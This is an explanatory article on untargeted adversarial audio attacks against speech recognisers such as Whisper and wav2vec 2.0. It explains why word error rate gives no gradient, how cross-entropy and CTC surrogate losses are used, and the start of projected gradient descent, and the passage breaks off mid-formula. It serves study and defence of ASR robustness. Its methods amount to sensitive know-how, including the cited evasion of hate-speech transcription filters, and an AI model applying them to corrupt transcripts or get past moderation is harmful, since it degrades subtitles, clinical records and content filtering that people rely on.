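# Adversarial perturbations that degrade speech recognition: surrogate losses for word error rate and why they work

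## How speech recognisers work and what a small perturbation is

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software turns recorded speech into text. Modern recognisers are neural networks trained on large collections of audio with matching transcripts. As with neural networks for images, small, carefully chosen changes to their input can make them produce errors. Anyone who can calculate how a recogniser's output depends on its input can compute a faint signal that, when added to a recording, makes the network return a wrong transcript while a person still hears the same words. Researchers call the added signal an adversarial perturbation and the altered recording an adversarial example.

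An attacker who only wants to make transcripts inaccurate aims to raise the word error rate, roughly the share of words transcribed incorrectly. Word error rate provides no useful gradient for improving the perturbation, so attacks instead increase a smoother quantity called a surrogate loss. Why this works, and when it fails, depends on how a recogniser converts sound to text.

The question matters because so much speech now passes through these systems. In *MORE*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) list live subtitling and clinical documentation among their uses, and a corrupted transcript does harm in both. Online platforms can also transcribe uploads to filter out hateful speech. In *There is more than one kind of robustness*, Olivier and Raj (2022) point out that an uploader could get past such a filter with a perturbation that garbles the transcript. The same technique can protect people.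 In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) compare it to a jamming signal against someone who obtains private recordings and tries to transcribe them automatically.

### From sound wave to text

A microphone and converter record speech by measuring the air pressure many times a second and storing each measurement as a number, called a sample. Whisper, the family of open models from OpenAI used in much of the recent attack research, works at 16,000 samples a second, so a two-second recording of "the cat sat on the mat" becomes a list of 32,000 numbers.

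*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes what Whisper does with that list. Whisper first cuts the signal into overlapping windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples), with a new window every 10 milliseconds. For each window, it computes the sound's energy in each of 80 frequency bands and takes the logarithm of each energy. The bands follow the mel scale, which, like human pitch perception, is finer at low frequencies than at high ones. The two-second sentence becomes about 200 columns of 80 numbers, called its log-mel features. Whisper always works on 30-second segments, so it fills the rest with silence.

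The features then enter the encoder, a stack of neural-network layers that turns them into a more abstract description of the sound. An early layer halves the number of time steps, leaving one vector of numbers for every 20 milliseconds. The encoder is a Transformer, a type of network in which the output at each time step can depend on the input at every other. A change to the sound at one moment can therefore alter the description of a word spoken a second earlier or later.

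The model turns this description into text in units called tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A second stack of layers, the decoder, gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary also includes special tokens. One marks the start of the transcript, others indicate the language and whether the task is transcription or translation, and the end token marks where the transcript finishes.

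Decoding means choosing a transcript from these probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search keeps a fixed number of partial transcripts and picks the best at the end, which helps when a less probable token leads to a more probable sentence. When Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper, they left it set to five candidates.

Every operation from the samples to the token probabilities is differentiable, so we can calculate how much a tiny increase in each of the 32,000 samples would raise or lower the probability of any token, given the tokens before it. These values form the gradient, which an attacker needs. Decoding is not differentiable, because it makes a discrete choice of token.

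### Writing token by token and labelling frame by frame

Whisper is an encoder-decoder model, and such a model writes its transcript in order. If *x* is the audio and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ are the tokens of a transcript, the model gives the whole transcript the probability

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) · … · P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁).

Each factor depends on the audio and on all the tokens already written. The decoder therefore learns a lot from its training transcripts about which words tend to follow others, and this usually improves accuracy. An early mistake also becomes part of the context for every later token. The transcript ends only when the model outputs the end token, so the model can stop far too early or continue well past the last spoken word.

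A connectionist temporal classification (CTC) model gives each short time step, or frame, its own set of probabilities over the letters of the alphabet and one extra symbol, the blank. It has no decoder of the kind described above. A common example builds on wav2vec 2.0, a network first trained on unlabelled audio. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (Tabrej, Deb and colleagues, 2025) explains that wav2vec 2.0 takes raw audio samples, with no log-mel step, and needs only one small added layer to become a recogniser.

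The software turns frame labels into text by merging adjacent repeated labels and then deleting the blanks. *Sequence Modeling With CTC* (Hannun, 2017) illustrates this rule step by step. If "–" stands for the blank, the frame sequences c c – a a – t and – c a t t – – both collapse to "cat". A double letter needs a blank in its middle, so l – l gives "ll" but l l gives "l". Because many frame sequences can collapse to the same transcript, the transcript's probability under CTC is the sum of their probabilities.

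Given the audio, a CTC model predicts the label at each frame independently. Unlike in Whisper, a wrong label therefore doesn't affect later labels, although errors can still spread through the encoder, where the frames share information. A CTC model also has no end token. Its output is empty if it labels every frame blank, and it can never contain more letters than there are frames.

Both designs are in current use. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 86 systems on 12 datasets. Models with a Transformer decoder had the best average accuracy, while CTC models were among the fastest. The accuracy gap can disappear on easy recordings. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), a wav2vec 2.0 CTC model and a Whisper model each got about 2% of the words wrong on clean recordings from LibriSpeech, a standard collection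 of read audiobooks.

### The perturbation and the attacker

Write the recording as a list of samples *x*. The perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, and the attacker submits *x* + δ. For the two-second sentence that leaves 32,000 numbers to choose. Each can be tiny, because the attacker picks them so that their effects on the output add up. Random noise of the same strength pushes the output in all directions at once, and most of the pushes cancel. (Raina and colleagues instead place a separate 0.64-second clip in front of the speech, which is a different way to spend the same sort of budget.)

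A targeted attack must make the recogniser produce a specific sentence chosen by the attacker, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong transcript, including gibberish. Untargeted attacks are much easier because many more transcripts count as success. With a vocabulary of *V* tokens, there are *V*ᵐ possible transcripts of *m* tokens, and an untargeted attack can produce any of them except the correct one. Gao and colleagues likewise describe the set of perturbations that spoil accuracy as relatively large because so many incorrect transcripts are possible.

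The effort Olivier and Raj put into each kind of attack fits this. For untargeted attacks on the medium-sized Whisper model, they ran 200 steps of projected gradient descent, a standard method that makes repeated small adjustments. This took about two minutes per recording on one graphics processor. They allowed the targeted attack 2,000 steps, or around 25 minutes, and had to alter the usual method because the first token of the target sentence was especially hard to force. They chose these settings themselves, so the figures don't measure the minimum effort needed.

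In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) set untargeted attacks aside as less interesting, arguing that they often introduce only spelling errors. This criticism is fair if one wrong letter counts as success. It is weaker when the attacker has to report how many words were wrong, which is why untargeted research relies so heavily on the word error rate.

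A description of an attack also has to state what the attacker can see. In the white-box setting, which Qin and colleagues adopt, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients through it. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit audio and see the output, but may still compute a perturbation on a different model whose weights are available, called a surrogate model, and hope that it also works on the hidden one. Anyone can download Whisper's weights, so the white-box assumption holds for every service that runs the published model unchanged.

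Most researchers in this area alter a digital file and feed it straight to the recogniser. Attacking through a loudspeaker and microphone is harder, because the room distorts the fine detail that the attack depends on. Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023), in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*, played targeted examples across a small office, including some they had trained to withstand simulated echoes. None was transcribed as exactly the target sentence until they tuned the simulation to that room's reverberation, and then 8.4% were.

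### Two limits on size

Without a limit on δ the task would be trivial, since loud enough noise ruins any transcript. Researchers use two main limits.

The maximum-amplitude bound requires |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every sample *i*, also written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Raina and colleagues set ε to 0.02. If samples run from −1 to 1, as they usually do, no sample changes by more than 2% of the largest possible value. Gao and colleagues set ε to the speech's peak amplitude divided by a chosen ratio, so quieter speech gets a quieter perturbation.

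The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the two signals over their whole length:

SNR = 20 · log₁₀(‖*x*‖ / ‖δ‖) decibels,

where ‖*x*‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared samples. The scale is logarithmic, and a higher figure means a quieter perturbation. Solving for the ratio gives ‖*x*‖ / ‖δ‖ = 10^(SNR/20). At 30 dB the perturbation is about 32 times smaller in amplitude than the speech, at 35 dB about 56 times, and at 40 dB exactly 100 times. Radford and colleagues class 40 dB as low noise in their own tests with random noise.

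An SNR is an average over the whole recording, so a perturbation can have large peaks even when the SNR is high. In a ten-second recording at 40 dB, concentrating all the perturbation's energy in a single tenth of a second makes it ten times larger there, a tenth of the average speech amplitude, without changing the SNR. Gao and colleagues add an amplitude bound for this reason.

The same amplitude bound implies different SNRs for different recordings. If *r* is the root-mean-square amplitude of the speech, a perturbation within the bound has an SNR of at least 20 · log₁₀(*r*/ε). For ε = 0.005 and fairly quiet speech with *r* = 0.05, this guarantees only 20 dB. Olivier and Raj report a much higher average of 38 dB for the same ε. A perturbation that filled the bound would reach 38 dB only on speech with *r* near 0.4, which is far louder than ordinary recordings, so either their perturbations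 stayed well inside the bound or the conversion to SNR gives too high a figure. Results at a stated amplitude bound are best kept separate from results at a stated SNR.

### What listeners hear

Neither limit measures audibility. Whether a listener hears a sound depends on its timing and frequency, mainly because of frequency masking, in which a loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies inaudible. Qin and colleagues built an attack around this effect. For each short window of the recording, they computed the level at each frequency below which the speech would mask an added sound. They then penalised only the perturbation's energy above that level.

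They asked 80 people recruited online whether single clips contained any background noise. Listeners said yes for 19% of untouched recordings, 66% of examples from an earlier attack with an amplitude bound, and 23% of the masked examples. The difference between 19% and 23% was not statistically significant, but listeners noticed some difference when they compared clips side by side. They called a masked example identical to its original 76% of the time, compared with 85% for pairs that really were identical.

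Ettenhofer and colleagues give the clearest evidence that SNR can rank perturbations in the wrong order. Their attack without masking averaged about 23 dB, and listeners rated 14% of its clips clean. Their masking attack averaged about 7 dB, which makes the perturbation roughly six times larger in amplitude relative to the speech, yet listeners rated 36% of its clips clean. (The abstract's claim that the masking attacks improved SNR contradicts the paper's own table.) Listeners rated 82% of the untouched recordings clean, so masking fell well short of hiding the change. The 25 listeners were the experimenters' colleagues and friends, who used their own phones and computers, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the reversal is large. Pizarro and colleagues instead report a segmental SNR, which is the average of the ratios computed for each frame. They describe it as closer to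 human hearing.

Listeners can notice a hiss and still understand the words. Ettenhofer and colleagues also asked their listeners to write down what they heard, and the listeners transcribed every version of the recording correctly. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) ran a similar test in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* and found no significant difference between listeners' errors on original and altered speech.

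All three listening studies used targeted attacks on recognisers other than Whisper. Olivier and Raj call their own perturbations, mostly at 35 to 40 dB, "near-imperceptible" without a listening test to support the claim. At those levels the speech has 56 to 100 times the amplitude of the added signal, so it will almost certainly stay intelligible. The decibel figure is not enough to determine whether a careful listener with headphones would notice something in the pauses, where no speech masks it.

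## Word error rate and why it gives no gradient

Researchers measure the damage a perturbation does by comparing the recogniser's output with a reference, usually a human transcript of the recording. A position-by-position comparison won't do, because one missing word shifts every later word out of place. *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022), a survey, gives this mismatch in length as the reason word error rate (WER) became the most popular measure. The formula is

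WER = (S + D + I) / N,

where N is the number of words in the reference. S counts substitutions, the reference words that the output replaces with other words. D counts deletions, the words missing from the output, and I counts insertions, the extra words in it.

If the reference is "turn the lights off now" and the output is "turn lights of now please", three edits are enough to turn the reference into the output: deleting "the", substituting "of" for "off", and inserting "please". The WER is therefore 3/5, or 60%. Comparing the two position by position would give four errors out of five, because only "turn" matches.

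### Finding the fewest edits

Many lists of edits can turn one text into the other. Deleting all five reference words and inserting all five output words would also work, but it would take ten edits. WER uses the shortest list, whose length is called the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. Scoring software computes this distance by dynamic programming, which solves the problem for short pieces of the texts and builds the full answer from them.

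Let d(i, j) be the fewest edits that turn the first *i* words of the reference into the first *j* words of the output. Turning *i* words into nothing takes *i* deletions, so d(i, 0) = i, and in the same way d(0, j) = j. Every other value follows from three neighbours:

d(i, j) = min { d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1, d(i−1, j−1) + c }.

The three options delete a reference word, insert an output word, or pair the two words with each other. The cost *c* of pairing is 0 if the words are identical and 1 if they differ. Filling in the table row by row for the example gives:

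| | (nothing) | turn | lights | of | now | please |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(nothing)** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **turn** | 1 | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **the** | 2 | **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **lights** | 3 | 2 | **1** | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **off** | 4 | 3 | 2 | **2** | 3 | 4 |
| **now** | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | **2** | **3** |

The answer, 3, is in the bottom right cell. The bold cells show the path to it. A step down deletes "the", the diagonal step to "of" is the substitution, and the last step, to the right, inserts "please".

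Some scoring software picks the alignment with the lowest weighted sum of edits, which may not have the fewest edits. By default, the program sclite, from the US standards institute NIST, gives insertions and deletions a weight of 3 and substitutions a weight of 4 while it looks for the best alignment, then counts every error as one. This favours alignments that keep more words correct. Suppose the reference is "please switch off the lights" and the output is "the lights are very bright". Five substitutions would give a WER of 100%, with a total weight of 20. Matching "the lights" requires three deletions and three insertions, with a total weight of 18, so sclite chooses that alignment and reports a WER of 120%. Differences this large are rare in ordinary transcripts but common in transcripts under attack.

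### Scores of 100% and above

An empty transcript has N deletions and no other errors, so it scores exactly 100%. That is as far as deletions can go. Each reference word can be deleted or substituted only once, so S + D can't exceed N, and any score above 100% needs insertions. The highest possible score is 1 + I/N, which has no fixed ceiling because an output can be any length. (In *On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, McCowan, Moore and colleagues (2005) put the limit at I/N, which leaves out the other two kinds of error.)

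McCowan and colleagues object that a measure without an upper limit is hard to interpret. In one of their examples, an output contains every reference word plus an equal number of invented ones. Its WER is 100%, the same as for an empty transcript, although a reader could still find everything the speaker said. They prefer to report recall (the share of reference words that the output gets right) and precision (the share of output words that are right). The padded transcript has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, while an empty one has a recall of zero. If an attack paper reports only a WER of 100%, readers can't tell which kind of transcript the attack produced.

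*TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) attacked four public models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic, using perturbations at a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, and WER exceeded 100% in all twelve combinations. It reached 164.2% for the medium-sized Whisper model on Arabic and 171.0% for MMS-1B, a multilingual CTC model, on Portuguese. By the limit above, those outputs contained at least 64 and 71 inserted words for every 100 words of reference. A note to the results attributes scores above 100% to "insertion/deletion errors", but deletions can't push WER above 100%.

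Nafez and colleagues attribute Whisper's insertions to repetition loops or fluent text unrelated to the audio, and those of CTC models to words being broken into fragments. In one of their Polish examples, "zbiory byty obfite" becomes "z biory ble o bfte". The three reference words become five wrong ones, so the WER is 5/3, or 167%, even though most of the letters are correct.

The character error rate (CER), which applies the same formula to characters instead of words, shows this. For the Polish fragment it is about 33%, counting spaces. In all twelve combinations, CER stayed below 90% while WER was above 100%. That pattern fits fragmentation well but Whisper's loops less well, since long runs of repeated words should also add insertions at the character level, so many of Whisper's extra words were probably short. Nafez and colleagues' example of Whisper's unrelated text has no net gain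 in words. A ten-word Portuguese sentence about a late train becomes a seven-word subtitle credit, which gives a WER of exactly 100%.

### Flat almost everywhere

To raise WER directly by gradient ascent, an attacker would need to know how WER changes when each audio sample changes slightly. For almost every recording, such slight changes leave WER the same.

At each step, the model computes token probabilities from a set of scores, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Let *m* be the smallest lead that any chosen token in the transcript has over its nearest rival. The scores vary continuously with the audio, so a small enough change to the audio moves each score by less than *m*/2. The first token then still has the highest score. The second step therefore has the same context as before, so its token also stays the same, and so on up to the end token. The transcript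 is unchanged, and so is the WER. This holds for a small change in any direction, so the gradient is zero.

The argument fails only when *m* is zero, at an exact tie. There, a tiny change to the input can replace one word with another. If that changes the number of errors, WER jumps and has no gradient at that point. Beam search compares the total scores of partial transcripts instead of the scores of single tokens, but it also switches transcripts only at a tie.

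WER as a function of the audio thus looks like a set of flat terraces separated by vertical steps. Suppose the recogniser starts by transcribing "turn the lights off now" correctly, and the only serious rival to any word is "of" in place of "off". If just these two candidates matter, a lead of *L* gives "off" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−L)). As a perturbation grows, the lead shrinks:

| Lead of "off" over "of" | Probability of "off" | WER |
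|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 0% |
| −0.1 | 48% | 20% |

By the third row, the perturbation has removed nine tenths of the lead, but WER is still zero. An attacker who measures only WER couldn't distinguish this perturbation from a useless one. The probability reflects the progress, and cross-entropy, the usual substitute for WER, is computed from such probabilities.

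A jump in WER can also be much larger than one word, since one wrong token in an encoder-decoder model can cause errors in all the later ones. If the end token becomes more probable than the first word of the transcript, the output is empty and WER jumps from 0% to 100%.

Estimating the gradient by trial doesn't help either. For a two-second recording, an attacker could nudge each of the 32,000 samples in turn, run the recogniser each time and score the result. With small nudges this would almost always produce 32,000 zeros. The standard attack moves each sample according to the sign of its gradient, and zero has no sign, so the perturbation would never leave its starting point. (Search methods that compare whole perturbations by their scores need no gradient, but pay for this in the number of trials.)

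### Decoding, normalisation and alignment

*Houdini* (Cisse, Neverova and colleagues, 2017), a paper on attacks designed around the final performance measure, describes measures such as WER as "combinatorial" and "non-decomposable". WER is combinatorial because it depends on choices among discrete arrangements of words, and non-decomposable because it isn't a sum of separate contributions from each position. In the running example, "lights" is the third word of the reference and the second word of the output. It counts as correct only because the best alignment treats the preceding "the" as deleted.

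Three discrete operations turn the token scores into the final percentage. The first is decoding, which Cisse and colleagues include in the error measure when they write the attacker's problem. Decoding keeps only which option scored highest and discards the margin, so a small change in the scores usually leaves the error rate unchanged.

The software then converts tokens into words and normalises them, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation. Several token sequences can produce the same words, so WER stays constant over a wider range of perturbations. For example, a perturbation may change the output from "off" to "Off" without changing WER. The CTC collapsing rule has the same effect, since changing one of two adjacent "a" labels to a blank can leave "cat" intact. Some scorers also accept alternative wordings. NIST gives the example of "what are" and "what're", either of which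 can count as correct when the speaker slurs the words.

Word error rate is also flat because the minimum over alignments is a whole number of edits. If "off" has already become "of", changing it further to "cough" still counts as one substitution, so an attack can't raise the error rate by replacing one wrong word with another.

Of these operations, only the decoding has to be replaced to get a usable gradient. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, made that replacement for the opposite purpose, to train better recognisers. People who train recognisers face the same obstacle as attackers, since they usually optimise cross-entropy and then judge the result by WER. The paper's alternative is the expected number of word errors,

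Σ P(*y* | *x*) · W(*y*, *y*\*),

where the sum runs over all possible transcripts *y*, *y*\* is the correct one, and W is the number of word errors between them. For any given pair of texts, W is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the audio. Normalisation and alignment can therefore stay exactly as they are inside W, because the gradient passes through the probabilities.

In the two-candidate example, the correct transcript has no errors and the one with "of" has a WER of 20%. The expected WER is therefore 20% times the probability of "of". This expected WER rises from 5.4% to 9.5% as the lead shrinks from 1.0 to 0.1. The full sum over transcripts has far too many terms to compute, so Prabhavalkar and colleagues approximated it with a small set of transcripts.

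### Conventions that change the score

Equally effective attacks on the same model can have very different reported WERs because researchers score long outputs in different ways. Gao and colleagues, whose attack makes Whisper's transcripts wrong and very long, cut each output to the length of the reference before scoring it and cap WER at 100%. They explain that meaningful recognition should occur in the first part of the output, and they measure the excess length separately. Some rule of this kind is useful because a single very long transcript with a WER of 2,500% would otherwise add five percentage points to an average over 500 recordings.

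The effect on individual scores is large. One of their examples has an eleven-word reference, "The Roman type of all these printers is similar in character." An earlier attack, designed to lengthen transcripts, makes Whisper output the first six words twice and then repeat an unrelated sentence four times, for a total of 36 words. The plain formula gives 29 errors and a WER of 264%, but the published figure is 72.73%, or eight errors. Cutting the output at exactly eleven words would leave five errors, or 45%, so the software must have made the cut a little later or split the words differently.

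Cutting the output to the reference's length doesn't always lower the score. If the output for "turn the lights off now" is "um turn the lights off now", the plain formula counts one insertion and gives a WER of 20%. Cutting the output to five words removes "now" and raises the WER to 40%. Capping WER at 100% can only lower a score, and it matters even when the average is well below 100%. Two recordings with WERs of 20% and 180% average 100% without a cap and 60% with one. Gao and colleagues' capped percentages therefore can't be compared directly with Nafez and colleagues' uncapped ones, and the two studies also differ in language and perturbation size.

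Researchers can compute WER for a test set by dividing the total errors by the total reference words, or by taking the mean of the WERs for each recording. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, which summarizes the scoring for an evaluation of spoken-document retrieval, lists both measures, though its second is a mean over news stories. The choice matters most when short recordings have very high WERs. Suppose an attack turns a two-word command into four unrelated words and causes one error in a twenty-word sentence. The individual WERs are 200% and 5%, so their mean is 102.5%, while the pooled WER is five errors in 22 words, or about 23%. Gao and colleagues average over utterances, which gives a short sentence as much weight as a long one.

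In work on targeted attacks, researchers may use the sentence the attacker wanted as the reference for WER. *Robustifying automatic speech recognition by extracting slowly varying features* (2021), a paper on defences, uses the true transcript for clean recordings and the attacker's sentence for altered ones. A high WER on the altered recordings then means that the attack failed, whereas for an untargeted attack it means that the attack succeeded.

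Even a correct human transcript rarely has a WER of zero. The NIST summary reports a WER of 10.3% for the human-made closed captions in its collection, and warns that transcript quality and the rules for mapping words affect whether results are comparable. Because part of any WER under attack was present before the attack, the increase over the WER on clean audio, scored identically, measures the damage better than the WER under attack alone.

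For Chinese, researchers generally use character error rate (CER) instead of WER, because written Chinese has no spaces between words and a WER would depend on how the software divided the text. NIST describes CER as the primary measure for Mandarin. Some researchers also use CER for attacks in other settings. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (2019), which looks for one perturbation that works on many recordings, reports a mean CER of 0.82 and a success rate of 72% on test recordings at one perturbation size. Neither figure can be converted to a WER, because the same number of wrong characters can fall in a few words or many. CER changes in smaller steps than WER, but it still counts whole edits after decoding, so its gradient is zero in the same places.

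## Cross-entropy as the substitute, and how the perturbation is computed

Since an error rate gives no usable gradient, attackers climb a quantity that they can compute before any decoding takes place. For Whisper and other encoder-decoder models, this surrogate loss is the cross-entropy of the correct transcript. If *x* is the audio and *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ are the correct tokens, the loss is

J(*x*, *y*) = −log P(*y* | *x*) = −[log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log P(*y*ₘ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ₋₁)].

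The logarithm turns the product of the token probabilities into a sum with one term per token. A token that the model is certain of adds nothing, one with a probability of 50% adds 0.69, and one with a probability of 1% adds 4.6. In the example from the previous section, as "off" loses its lead over "of", its term rises from 0.31 to 0.47 and then 0.64 while WER stays at zero, and it reaches 0.74 once the word has changed. In *MORE*, Gao and colleagues call cross-entropy a "differentiable proxy for WER".

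### Teacher forcing and the choice of transcript

During the cross-entropy calculation, the decoder receives the correct earlier tokens as context, even where it would have predicted different ones. This method, called teacher forcing, is also used to train recognisers. It removes the discrete choice of tokens, so every operation from the audio to the loss is differentiable. It is also fast, because all the contexts are known in advance and the decoder can process every position in a single pass.

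The drawback is that the loss may not reflect what the model will write after an early mistake. If the perturbed audio makes the model write "burn the lights", the term for "off" is still computed as if the transcript began with "turn the lights".

Researchers also differ on which transcript they treat as correct. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan, 2026) uses the true transcript of each recording. *Audio Adversarial Examples for Robust Hybrid CTC/Attention Speech Recognition* (Kürzinger, Chavez Rosas and colleagues, 2020) uses the model's own output for the unaltered recording. This is meant to avoid label leaking, in which a model easily finds the original label because the alteration is simple and predictable.

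The choice of reference also affects which words the attack works on. If the model already mishears a word in the clean recording, the human transcript adds a large loss term for that word, so the attack works on a word that is already wrong. With the model's own output as the reference, every term is for a word that the model initially outputs and the attack can still change. This option also works without a human transcript.

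Software may add the terms or average them, but dividing by the number of tokens doesn't change the sign of any derivative, so the choice makes no difference to an attack that uses only the signs. Giving the tokens unequal weights does make a difference. Kürzinger and colleagues suspected that a sum over the whole transcript would dilute the noise that matters for any one word, so they also tried summing over a short window of tokens. On a synthetic sentence, a window of three tokens changed "gave christina a present" to "game christian out priasant" and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. They then combined the gradients from windows along the whole sentence, which spread the errors more widely. For their targeted attack, Olivier and Raj doubled the weight of the first token, which was the hardest to force.

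### How the loss depends on the scores

At each position, the decoder gives every token *k* in its vocabulary a score *z*ₖ. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

If *c* is the correct token, its term in the loss is

−log *p*_c = −*z*_c + log Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The derivative of the second part with respect to *z*ₖ is exp(*z*ₖ) divided by the sum, which is just *p*ₖ. The first part contributes −1 for the correct token and nothing for the others. The gradient is therefore

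∂J/∂*z*ₖ = *p*ₖ − 1 for the correct token, and *p*ₖ for every other token.

The first value is negative and the others are positive, so gradient ascent on the loss lowers the correct token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its probability. The attacker doesn't have to choose a wrong word, because the most likely wrong token gets the largest increase. The values add up to zero, so the other tokens' scores rise in total by exactly as much as the correct token's score falls.

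The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the correct token's logit depends on how confident the model is in that token. It is −0.01 when the model gives the token a probability of 99%, and −0.5 at 50%. Tokens the model is unsure of therefore contribute more to the summed gradient.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the first is correct. The gradient is (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09). With a step size of 1, the attacker adds these values to the scores, then computes a new gradient and repeats:

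| Steps taken | Scores | Probabilities | Loss | Most probable token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00, 1.00, 0.00 | 67%, 24%, 9% | 0.41 | first (correct) |
| 1 | 1.67, 1.24, 0.09 | 54%, 35%, 11% | 0.62 | first (correct) |
| 2 | 1.20, 1.60, 0.20 | 35%, 52%, 13% | 1.05 | second (wrong) |

The first step raises the loss by half but leaves the output unchanged. The second step starts from that progress and changes the word.

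A real attack can't edit the scores directly. It changes the audio, and each sample can influence the scores of all tokens at all positions. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to sample *x*ᵢ is

∂J/∂*x*ᵢ = Σₜ Σₖ (∂J/∂*z*ₜₖ) · (∂*z*ₜₖ/∂*x*ᵢ),

where *t* runs over the positions in the transcript. The first factor is the gradient derived above, and the second measures how strongly the sample affects that score. A change that lowers the score of "off" may also make "lights" more secure. The best direction for the audio is therefore a compromise between all the tokens, and the scores rarely move as neatly as they do in the table.

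### The corresponding loss for CTC models

A CTC model has no decoder to give the correct earlier tokens to, but it does assign a probability to the whole transcript. Graves (2006), in *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, introduced the corresponding loss. In the form that Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, use for their attacks, it is

J(*x*, *y*) = −log Σ_π Πₜ *p*ₜ(πₜ).

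Here *p*ₜ(*k*) is the probability of label *k* at frame *t*, and the sum runs over every alignment π, a sequence of frame labels that collapses to the correct transcript. These sequences often repeat a label. Hugging Face's *CTC architectures* explains that one frame covers 20 milliseconds, so a character that lasts longer appears several times in the output.

A small example has two frames and three labels: "a", "o" and the blank, written "–". Three alignments collapse to the transcript "a": "a a", "a –" and "– a". If the first frame gives "a" a probability of 0.6, "o" 0.1 and the blank 0.3, and the second gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the alignments have probabilities of 0.18, 0.36 and 0.09. These add up to 0.63, so the loss is 0.46. Greedy decoding picks "a –", which collapses to the correct transcript.

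The gradient follows from the same reasoning as before. Let *s*ₜ(*k*) be the share of that total that comes from alignments with label *k* at frame *t*. Then

∂J/∂*z*ₜₖ = *p*ₜ(*k*) − *s*ₜ(*k*).

If only one alignment were possible, the share would be 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and this would be the ordinary cross-entropy gradient. For the example, the values are:

| Frame | Label | Probability | Share | Gradient |
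|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 0.60 | 0.86 | −0.26 |
| 1 | o | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 1 | – | 0.30 | 0.14 | +0.16 |
| 2 | a | 0.30 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| 2 | o | 0.10 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| 2 | – | 0.60 | 0.57 | +0.03 |

Increasing the loss lowers "a" in both frames. The blank gets a large push in the first frame, where it competes with "a", but almost none in the second, where the most likely correct alignment already uses it. "O" belongs to no correct alignment, so it rises by its full probability in each frame. A real recording has too many alignments to list, but dynamic programming computes both the total and the shares efficiently.

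*aaeCAPTCHA* (2022), which uses adversarial audio in tests meant to tell people from bots, increases the CTC loss of DeepSpeech, an older recogniser trained to minimise that loss. Prescott and colleagues also increase the loss each model was trained to minimise, using teacher-forced cross-entropy for Whisper and CTC loss for wav2vec 2.0. Their attack is otherwise the same for both models.

For recognisers with both a CTC layer and a decoder, Kürzinger and colleagues compute one perturbation from each loss and add them with chosen weights. With equal weights, an input value changes by the full amount where the two perturbations have the same sign, but they cancel where their signs are opposite. On both of their example sentences, this mixture caused fewer character errors than the decoder's loss alone, and the cancellation may be part of the reason.

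### Projected gradient descent step by step

Projected gradient descent (PGD) turns either loss into a perturbation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, popularised it for image classifiers. For audio, the method repeats the update

δ ← Π[δ + α · sign(∇J(*x* + δ, *y*))],

where ∇J is the list of derivatives with respect to the samples, α is the step size, and Π returns the perturbation to its permitted size.

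Each round begins with a forward pass, in which the software computes the features of *x* + δ, runs the network on them and calculates the loss. Ordinary feature-extraction code often doesn't support gradients, so Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks against ASR*, built a differentiable extractor that produces 80 log-energy values per frame. *aaeCAPTCHA* used a differentiable version of DeepSpeech's features for the same reason.

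Kürzinger and colleagues avoided the problem by perturbing the features directly. This is enough to test a network, but feature extraction discards part of the signal, so nobody can turn the altered features back into an exact recording. Their perturbation size of 0.3 is in feature units, so it can't be compared with a limit on audio samples.

A backward pass then applies the chain rule from the loss through the decoder, the encoder and the feature extractor to the samples. This procedure, called backpropagation, gives all 32,000 derivatives for a two-second recording at once. Training uses the same procedure to change the model's weights, whereas the attack changes the audio and keeps the weights fixed.

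Next comes the signed step. Every sample with a positive derivative goes up by α and every sample with a negative one goes down by α, however large or small the derivative is. This looks wasteful, but it is the best use of a limit on amplitude. For a small perturbation, the loss changes by approximately

J(*x* + δ, *y*) − J(*x*, *y*) ≈ Σᵢ *g*ᵢδᵢ,

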